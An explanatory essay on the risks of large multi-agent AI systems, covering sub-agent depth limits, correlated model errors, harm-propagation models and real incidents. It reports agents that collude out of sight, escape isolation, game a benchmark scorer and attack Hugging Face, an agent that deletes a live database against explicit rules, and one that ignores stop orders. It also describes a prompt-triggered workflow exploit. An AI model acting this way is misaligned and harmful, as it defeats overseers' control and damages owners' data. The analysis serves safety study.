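Claude Code first allowed more nesting and then added limits. Sub-agents became able to start others in version 2.1.172, released on 9 June 2026, according to a guide by Kno2gether that cites Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. The feature was on by default, with a limit of five layers. Anthropic's documentation still described sub-agents as unable to start others.

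Version 2.1.217 later added the limit of 20 running sub-agents. Version 2.1.219 introduced a default target size for workflows, which is fewer than 10 agents for most users. Before that, Claude chose the size without guidance. The target is advisory, so a request that calls for more agents overrides it. By November, the default depth had fallen from five layers to three. If each agent starts five sub-agents, this reduces the maximum number of descendants from 3,905 to 155. It is unclear whether actual runaways led to these changes.

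Another change removed a way for outsiders to start large numbers of agents. A user can start a workflow by typing "ultracode" in a request. Before version 2.1.210, the word also worked in text that reached the session from elsewhere, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so anyone able to post such a comment could have started a workflow at the owner's expense. The word now works only in prompts the user types.

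Codex seems to have moved towards more delegation. In June, OpenAI wrote that Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, it said a project's instruction file could also ask for them. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the highest setting let the model delegate without being asked. The depth setting and the warning about repeated fan-out no longer appeared, although a limit may remain inside the program. OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*, also included a token budget for a run, which was still in development and off by default.

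### A rule that agents must keep some of the work

Any numerical cap can stop a useful tree of sub-agents as well as a runaway one. Ehrlich and Blackman propose replacing the depth limit with a rule about what an agent may delegate, and they built this rule into a coding agent called Volt. To start another sub-agent, a sub-agent has to state which work it will hand over and which it will keep. If it can't name any work to keep, the scaffold rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the task itself.

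The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, which has no parent, or to read-only agents that can't start others. It also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work between several parallel sub-agents.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that nested delegation must end, even without a depth limit, if each agent has to hand over less than it received, because the task shrinks at every level until some agent has to do it. The argument works for tasks that the scaffold can count. If the first agent has twelve files to check and every agent keeps at least one, the chain can't have more than twelve agents, because the number of files left is a whole number that falls at each step and can't go below zero.

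A task described in words has no such number. The model writes the statement itself, and Ehrlich and Blackman don't describe any check that the agent later does the work it listed as its own, so an agent could write almost anything in that field and then wait for its sub-agent.

The rule can fail even if every agent is honest. Suppose an agent assigned to fix a bug hands over "find and fix the bug" and keeps "check the fix and report back". Its sub-agent then does the same. Every agent in this chain has named real work that it intends to do, but the task it hands over never gets smaller, because the checking is extra work that delegation created. A model could easily split a task this way, since checking a sub-agent's work is sensible.

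The exception for side-by-side work leaves a larger gap. Each sibling can split its own part of the task in the same way, which creates the nested chains that Ehrlich and Blackman say splitting between siblings avoids. Volt has a tool that runs a sub-agent on every item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the tool themselves. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this has never recursed without end in their use, probably because each level works on something smaller, such as the files within one repository.

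The rule doesn't make the parts smaller, though. An agent might give two sub-agents the whole problem and ask each to try a different approach. If each of them did the same, there would be 2,046 sub-agents after ten layers, and the rule would not have applied to any of them.

Even when the rule guarantees that spawning stops, the tree can be far too large. With 1,000 files to check, each agent could keep one file and pass the rest to a sub-agent. Every step would satisfy the rule, but the chain would be about 1,000 agents long.

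Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests and take this as confirmation that the rule is sufficient. This is weak evidence because their benchmark was Oolong, which consists of questions about long documents. Such questions divide naturally into smaller parts, so runaway delegation might have been just as rare without the rule. A harder test would compare runs with and without the rule on tasks that don't divide.

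The rule would be stronger if the scaffold did the counting. If the task is a list of files, the scaffold could record which files each agent has and accept a delegation only if the sub-agent's list is shorter than its parent's. When an agent starts several sub-agents in parallel, the scaffold would have to check each list this way and make sure that no two sub-agents receive the same file. This would guarantee that delegation eventually stops, but only for work that comes as a list.

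The rule may still make an agent reconsider, since an agent about to pass on its whole task has to notice that it is keeping nothing. A depth limit is a simpler way to guarantee that the chain ends. If every agent in Claude Code passed on its whole task, the third sub-agent would have no tool for starting a fourth and would have to do the job itself, though the user would have paid for two sub-agents that only relayed messages.

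## How one misjudgement spreads across many agents

A tree of agents can do harm even if it soon stops growing, because each agent may make a mistake. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of a harmful error, such as deleting needed files. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the errors come from a shared flaw that affects either every agent or none, the chance of any error is only 1%, but all 100 agents would make it.

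| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per run | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more agents err | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that ten test runs reveal the problem | 99.996% | 9.6% |

Whether independent errors or a shared error is worse depends on the harm. Independent errors are much worse if one leaked password is enough to cause a disaster, while a shared error is worse if a company can restore a few deleted folders but not a hundred at once. A shared error is also harder to find, because ten test runs of 100 agents give only ten chances of seeing it.

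Most groups lie somewhere between these cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. It depends on each model's error rate, p1 and p2, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

```
P(both wrong) = p1 × p2 + ρ × sqrt(p1 × (1 - p1) × p2 × (1 - p2))

p1 = p2 = 1%:   ρ = 0      ->   0.01%
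                ρ = 0.36   ->   0.37%
                ρ = 1      ->   1%
```

In one test, errors by models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36. If two agents with 1% error rates had the same correlation, then when one failed, the other would have a 37% chance of failing too, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The tested models had error rates far above 1%, so this example only illustrates how much a moderate correlation matters when errors are rare.

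### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model have identical parameters, so when they receive the same context, they assign the same probabilities to each possible next token and differ only in which token is randomly chosen. If the model tends to read "old" in the instruction "clear out the old records" as covering records that are still in use, most of the copies will make that mistake. Errors that come from the random choice, such as a mistyped file name, are closer to independent across copies.

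Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was about two percentage points higher if the same company had made both models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

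Some of this agreement is chance, since two random guesses among three wrong options match a third of the time. But the measured rates are well above that. Copies of one model with the same prompt should agree at least as often as different models do, though neither study tested copies working as agents.

Sub-agents usually receive different tasks, which makes identical mistakes less likely but also removes a safeguard. As *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, agents with different subtasks provide no redundancy, because one agent's correct answer can't replace another's wrong one.

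Giving sub-agents different tasks also doesn't protect against a mistake in something they all rely on. Suppose a parent agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and tells 20 sub-agents that they may overwrite it. Each may carry out its task perfectly and still destroy live data. All 20 errors come from the parent's misjudgement, so using a better model for the sub-agents might not prevent them.

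### Agents that think and agents that act

The harm a tree of agents can do depends on how many of them are able to cause it, which may be far fewer than the total. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates the two counts. In its example, a coding agent that has to repair a live service starts sub-agents to diagnose the fault and draft a fix. Most of them work in a disposable copy of the code, and eventually one asks for permission to install the fix on the live service.

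Wang treats an agent as sandboxed if controls outside the agent make a specified harm impossible. For example, an agent that has only a copy of the code and no network connection can't break the live service. But if the harm is exposing private data, an agent that can read the data may already be outside the sandbox.

Sandboxed agents cost money but don't add to the risk of the specified harm, so the reproduction number for harm includes only sub-agents with authority to act. If an agent with this authority starts m sub-agents on average, and each receives the same authority with probability s, the reproduction number is R = m × s. If a scaffold gives every sub-agent its parent's permissions, s is 1.

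Suppose each acting agent causes harm with probability p, and let h be the chance that the whole tree does no harm. For that to happen, the first agent must do no harm, which has probability 1 − p, and so must the smaller tree below each of its acting sub-agents. Each of those trees has the same chance h, so with K acting sub-agents the chance for all of them is h^K. Wang's calculations assume that K follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. Averaging h^K over this distribution gives:

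```
h = (1 - p) × exp(R × (h - 1))

chance of harm = 1 - h
```

The equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The table solves it for an agent that starts three sub-agents on average.

| Sub-agents given authority | R | Chance of harm at p = 0.1% | Chance of harm at p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| One in three | 1 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Two in three | 2 | 79.7% | 79.7% |

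When R is below one, the chance of harm is roughly p multiplied by the expected number of acting agents, 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.5, the expected number is two, so if each agent has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, the risk for the whole tree is about 0.2%. Reducing each agent's risk by a factor of ten reduces the tree's risk by about the same factor.

At R = 1, the chance of harm is approximately √(2p), which gives 4.5%, slightly above the exact value. The square root comes from rare but very large trees, which contain most of the agents. Making each agent ten times safer therefore reduces the risk only about threefold.

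When R, the average number of sub-agents each agent spawns, is above one, making agents safer can't reduce the chance of harm below the chance that the tree of agents grows forever. At R = 2, that chance is 79.7%. An endless tree contains infinitely many acting agents, so however small the chance p that each one causes harm, one eventually will. Wang gives a similar example with R at 1.4, where reducing p from 0.5% to 0.001% lowers the chance of harm only from 51.9% to 51.1%.

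Real trees are finite, and limiting their depth changes the result considerably. With R at 2 and p at 0.1%, the same calculation gives a 1.5% chance of harm with three layers of sub-agents, 6% with five and 62% with ten. Claude Code's change from five layers to three during 2026 would cut the risk to a quarter in this example. A cap on the total number of agents can protect less. If a run reached a cap of 1,000 agents and all of them could act, independent errors at 0.1% each would give a 63% chance of harm.

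The model also assumes that all acting agents have the same p and the same average number of acting sub-agents, and that they fail independently. Copies of one AI model probably don't fail independently. As in the example of 100 agents, assuming independence tends to overstate the chance that any agent fails and understate how many fail when at least one does.

Wang adds a correction for a defect that every agent shares. If the defect is present with probability γ and always causes harm, the total risk is γ plus (1 − γ) times the risk from the branching model. With γ at 1%, R at 0.5 and p at 0.1%, the total is 1.2%. The shared defect accounts for 1 percentage point of that, so improving the individual agents cannot bring the total below 1%.

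The value of p can also be wrong because of how a parent chooses which sub-agents may act. Suppose half of all candidates are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm. Tests on all candidates would correctly give an average risk of 1%. But if the parent grants authority mainly to candidates working on the difficult parts of a job, and these are the risky half, the average risk among the sub-agents that act is close to 2%. The same selection can happen at every layer.

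Wang supports the mathematical results with simulations but has no data from deployed agents. Nobody seems to have measured R for acting agents in a real product, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is most useful for identifying R as the number to control. A system can start many agents to explore a problem and still keep R below one if only a few are allowed to act. Wang proposes a shared risk budget to enforce this.

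### How much errors grow in agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google and MIT, reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is often cited to show the danger of using many agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Each team of agents had about the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

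In an independent team, agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its agents could also message each other directly. The last two columns below are calculated from the average success rates.

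| Team structure | Published error amplification | Share of tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 factor as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which they estimated from the tokens in records of the runs. It can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factor also did not significantly predict how well a team performed after they accounted for other measures of coordination.

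*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) has a simpler model of the same problem. It assumes that n agents do separate parts of a task, each part fails independently with probability p, and one failed part ruins the result. The team then fails at most n times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, each part's failure rate drops to (1 − d)p. For ten agents with a 1% error rate, the chance of failure is 9.6% without a coordinator and 2.5% with one that catches three-quarters of the errors. The paper sets this model beside the 17.2 and 4.4 factors, but those factors measure extra work, so they don't confirm the model.

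Kim and colleagues' counts of factual errors are better evidence that checking helps. Teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions, such as an agent ignoring a fact that had come up earlier. The omission rate was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

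Checking also uses part of the budget, and the teams' results depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

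The teams had at most nine agents, so the study can't show what happens to errors among hundreds of agents. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a team of agents. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents repeated the claim or relied on it in their output, depending on the team's structure. In the model they fitted to the results, agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it.

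Their model has a threshold much like a reproduction number of one in epidemiology. Suppose each agent reads messages from k others, each message from an agent that believes a claim has probability β of persuading the reader, and a believer drops the claim with probability δ in each round. A claim that few agents believe then tends to spread if k × β is greater than δ. This doesn't require any agent to start another, so a team of fixed size can spread an error even when the scaffold forbids sub-agents.

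In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this spread from the behaviour of individual agents. They ran each question with and without a planted error, which they gave either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared input. They measured how much of the error each agent passed on, then combined those measurements along the routes that messages took through the team.

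Across three models and six team structures, the method's predictions of which set-ups were most susceptible had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Giving retrieved documents to the agent that the first method identified as a weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. This suggests that giving one well-chosen agent extra evidence can help a team without having every agent check everything.

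More capable agents may still accept another agent's error. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models defer more to confident answers from earlier agents. If so, a model that makes fewer mistakes itself could still pass on more of other agents' mistakes.

### When agents check one another

Having agents check one another's work helps less when they miss the same errors. If one agent misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%, and their misses are independent, the rates multiply and both miss only 0.5%. But if the first agent also misses every error the second misses, the pair misses 5%, which is ten times as many and no better than the second agent alone.

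Voting also depends on the voters making independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time on the main set of questions. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

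Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × φ)

φ = 0.391:   k = 9     ->   2.2
             k = 100   ->   2.5
```

Another 91 models with the same correlation would therefore add about a third of a vote. All nine models missed the correct answer on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous.

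When most models share a misconception, a majority vote can discard the correct answer of a model that avoids it. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families. Pairing models across families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered as much as the overlap, so choosing a more accurate checker may help more than choosing one from another company.

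In a small comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. It found only 12 such cases, too few to establish how often this happens.

A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and this test could prove that at least 11% were. The test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

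Some designs for large teams cope well with failed agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish findings to a shared store instead of waiting for assigned teammates. Performance kept improving as teams grew to 128 agents. The team also tolerated an agent that failed at every step, because that agent published nothing and the others carried on. An agent that published a confident falsehood would be harder to tolerate than a silent one, since the others build on one another's messages.

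Checking is more likely to work if the checker has something the first agent lacked. A test suite can reject code that every agent considers correct, and a document can contradict a belief that every model shares. In Kim and colleagues' study, checking reduced errors most in financial analysis, where the results were structured numbers that an agent could verify.

It also helps to know where a claim came from, because five agents that repeat another agent's claim add no evidence for it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that tracks each claim through the team's messages and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It prevented a planted false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

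### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, a project to cheat on a test spread through hundreds of OpenAI agents and led to an attack on another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

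OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Roughly 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

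The apparent motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. However, they believed from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would help them understand the scorer well enough to fool it. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack.

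The belief was wrong because OpenAI had not included that check, so the scorer would probably have accepted the flags the agents already had. A single misjudgement, drawn from a document that any agent could read and then repeated on the board, kept hundreds of them working on a problem that didn't exist. Agents even warned newcomers not to look at the flags, in case the scorer disqualified them.

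More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the board's research, and they were inclined to help their "peers". Having hundreds of agents read the same messages therefore did not stop the attack from spreading.

The agents may have made the same error independently or spread it through messages. Most ran on the same model and had the same kind of task, so many might have reached the same decision alone. But hundreds switched to the attack after one agent posted a method and another confirmed that it worked, which suggests that they influenced each other. One coordinating agent also sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work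 that traced back to it. Both causes probably contributed. Separating them would require running similar agents without the board, which Wijk and colleagues could not do because they had no access to the main model.

The 90% figure also covers only agents already using the board, a small part of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started. It doesn't show that nine in ten copies of the model would join such an attack if they encountered it another way.

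The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period covered and could redact material, although the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They spent six days at the company and analysed most of the records using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which they found made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. They estimate that the data behind the main counts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

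The agents divided up the work, tried different methods and built on one another's results, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so this was not a simple loop. OpenAI had started all of the agents itself, so it was not a spawning tree either. The number of agents working on the same project multiplied, and a limit on nesting depth would not have affected that. In Wang's terms, the agents should have counted as sandboxed and unable to cause this harm, but the sandbox failed, so far more agents could act than OpenAI had intended.

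## When actions repeat faster than people can intervene

The harm an agent causes depends on how quickly people respond as well as on what the agent does. An owner has plenty of time to notice and stop an agent that deletes one email an hour, but an agent that deletes one every two seconds can remove hundreds before the owner has worked out what is happening.

### A simple model of the damage

A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four quantities:

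```
damage = actions per second × harm per action × number of agents × response time

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop
```

Suppose an agent takes one harmful action every two seconds, and somebody notices after ten minutes and stops it at once. By then the agent has acted 300 times. Twenty such agents would have acted 6,000 times. If the person needs five more minutes to decide what to do and another five to shut the agents down, the total rises to 12,000.

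A slow agent can do as much damage as a fast one if nobody is watching. An agent that takes one action an hour reaches 300 actions in twelve and a half days, and some failures go unnoticed for much longer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that one case had gone undetected for months.

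Different limits act on different parts of the formula. The table applies each one separately to the 20 agents that run for ten minutes.

| Limit | What it changes | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6,000 |
| One action every ten seconds per agent | Actions per second | 1,200 |
| Five agents at a time | Number of agents | 1,500 |
| An alert that leads to a stop after one minute | Response time | 600 |
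| A trash folder that keeps deleted items | Harm per action | 6,000, but reversible |
| 100 actions for the whole run | The total | 100 |

The 100-action limit is the only one in the table that caps the total number of actions even if nobody responds. The limits on speed and on the number of agents only give people more time to respond.

An alert can also help less than it seems to, because the agents keep acting while people respond. Suppose the alert goes off after 100 actions, and twenty agents together reach that number in ten seconds. If people then take five minutes to decide what to do and stop them, the agents will take another 3,000 actions at that rate.

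### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that every action does equal harm, which is often wrong. If the first command deletes a company's only database, all the damage is done after one action, and responding faster doesn't reduce it.

Damage also stops growing when the agent has nothing left to damage. At one deletion every two seconds, an agent empties an inbox of 200 messages in six minutes and 40 seconds. Cutting the owner's response time from ten minutes to seven wouldn't save any messages, but cutting it to three would save 110.

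In other cases the damage grows faster than the formula predicts. The agent that scanned DN42 created duplicate servers, and each one kept adding to the bill after the agent had moved on. The number of agents may grow too. If each agent acts every two seconds and the number of agents doubles every two minutes, starting from one, they take about 2,700 actions in ten minutes, compared with 300 for a single agent. Stopping them after five minutes would limit the total to about 400 actions, so halving the response time would prevent 85% of them.

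The quantities can also affect one another. A burst of activity may slow the tools people use to monitor it, and a hurried repair may make more programs faulty. Both happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

### How a retry repeats an effect

Repeated actions don't require a confused model. They can also come from a sensible response to a lost message.

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund a customer $50. The service pays the money, but the connection fails before its confirmation reaches the agent. The agent sees only that the request timed out, which is also what it would see if the request had never reached the service. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $100, but if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

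Rare failures add up when agents do a lot of work. If 1% of confirmations get lost and the agent retries until it receives one, 10,000 refunds of $50 each produce about 101 extra payments, worth $5,050. If no confirmations get through, two nested layers of code that each make four attempts would send 16 refunds, or $800, for one tool call.

Retrying an action has no further effect if the action is idempotent. Formally, f(f(x)) = f(x), where f is the action and x is the state of the system. Setting an account balance to $50 is idempotent, while adding $50 to it is not. Deleting message 512 is idempotent because it can be deleted only once, but deleting the oldest message is not, because each repeat deletes another one.

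A refund isn't naturally idempotent, because repeating it pays the customer again, but a unique request key can make it so. Before the first attempt, the scaffold creates a key for the refund, such as "refund-8841" for order 8841, and sends it with the request. The payment service finds no record of the key, so it pays the $50 and stores the key with the result. If the confirmation is lost, the scaffold repeats the request with the same key. This time the service finds the key, so it returns the stored result as confirmation and doesn't pay again.

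For this to work, the service has to save the payment and the key together. If it crashed after making the payment but before saving the key, the next attempt would pay again. It also has to reserve the key as soon as a request arrives, or two agents that send the same key at the same time could both trigger a payment.

A scaffold might create a random key for every tool call, which prevents duplicates when the code below the model retries a call. But in an agent, unlike in ordinary software, the model may also respond to a timeout message by writing a new tool call. The scaffold then gives that call a new key, and the service pays the refund twice. A key built from the order number avoids this, although it would also block a second refund that the customer was owed on the same order.

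Request keys prevent duplicates of one action, but they don't make the action itself safe. An agent that wrongly refunds 200 different orders has a valid key for each refund. Deleting a database is also idempotent, but the first deletion destroys the data.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital kept sending orders to the stock market after customers' orders had already been filled, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program did not use AI, but there is an unusually detailed public record of the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

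Knight's order router filled each customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function in the router, Power Peg, stopped when a running count of those shares reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the count to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

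When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in July 2012, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the missed server on 1 August, it ran Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, so the effect was much like losing every confirmation.

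The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

Noticing the problem took little of that time, because senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. They could have known earlier. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails, starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the opening, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

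Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. In terms of the damage formula, they were trying to shorten the response time but instead increased the number of faulty programs.

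The unexplained trades built up in a Knight account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the router within about one second. Knight instead relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

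The SEC concluded that without suitable controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". It suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault even if no one understood its cause. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Stopping an agent quickly does little good if one command does all the damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion was a single request to the company's hosting provider, Railway, and took nine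 seconds.

The agent was doing a routine job when its login credentials didn't work. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched the local files for another way in and found an access token, a code that lets a program use an account. It used the token to delete a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the token worked across test and live systems, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data.

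Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution about details from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation from the text in its context, so the explanation isn't a reliable record of why it sent the command.

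PocketOS at first had no easy way to recover the data and began rebuilding what it could by hand. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, but Crane wrote of "a 30-hour timeline", which may cover only the time up to his post. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

This case involved no repeated actions, and speed mattered less than the headlines suggest. A deletion that took nine minutes would have done the same harm if nobody was watching. The harm came from giving one token so much power and from keeping the backups where the same command could delete them. Telling the agent not to do anything destructive was evidently no substitute for giving it a token that couldn't delete live data.

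Railway has since added a delay before deletions, according to Particle.news. This lets people prevent data loss without having to act faster than the agent, as long as they respond before the delay ends. With a 48-hour delay, for example, an owner who noticed a mistaken deletion after a day could still cancel it.

### An inbox its owner could not protect

Two months earlier, an agent had caused damage through many small actions. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out the agent program OpenClaw on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed her instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it began deleting messages without asking.

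Yue saw what was happening and used her phone to order the agent to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message while the deletions continued. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb".

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says that it deleted and archived hundreds. *Summer Yue*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. It is unclear whether Yue got the deleted messages back. The archived ones were probably easy to restore, because archiving only moves a message out of the inbox.

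The failure seems to have occurred on the real inbox and not the test one because the real inbox was larger. LatestLY reports that it happened during "compaction", when the scaffold summarises a long history. The summary may have left out Yue's instruction to wait. This explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why weeks of testing on a small inbox revealed no problem, since the test never produced a history long enough to need summarising.

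The stop messages may have failed for a related reason. Some scaffolds hold new messages until the current run ends, and even if the model had received Yue's, it might not have acted on them. Ending the program on the computer works whatever the model does, but Yue had to reach the computer first.

A single deletion would have been a small annoyance, but the agent made many in quick succession. Yue noticed early enough that she could have saved some of her mail if she had been able to stop the agent from her phone. At one deletion every two seconds, she would have lost another 30 emails for each minute she spent sending messages that had no effect.

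The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls in under an hour is a similar case of rapid repetition. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that repair computer systems, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the problem with further actions based on it. For instance, an agent trying to restore a failing service might restart it repeatedly, interrupting it each time. Knight's technicians made a similar mistake, though at human speed, when they removed working code from seven servers.

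### Can people supervise large groups of agents?

Yue lost control of one agent while she was watching it. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can't keep track of a large group of agents. He believes that agents need a person in the loop to ensure good behaviour and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", so he wants large swarms outlawed.

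His examples include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face and an earlier attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. He also opposes having agents monitor one another and wants people to monitor them instead.

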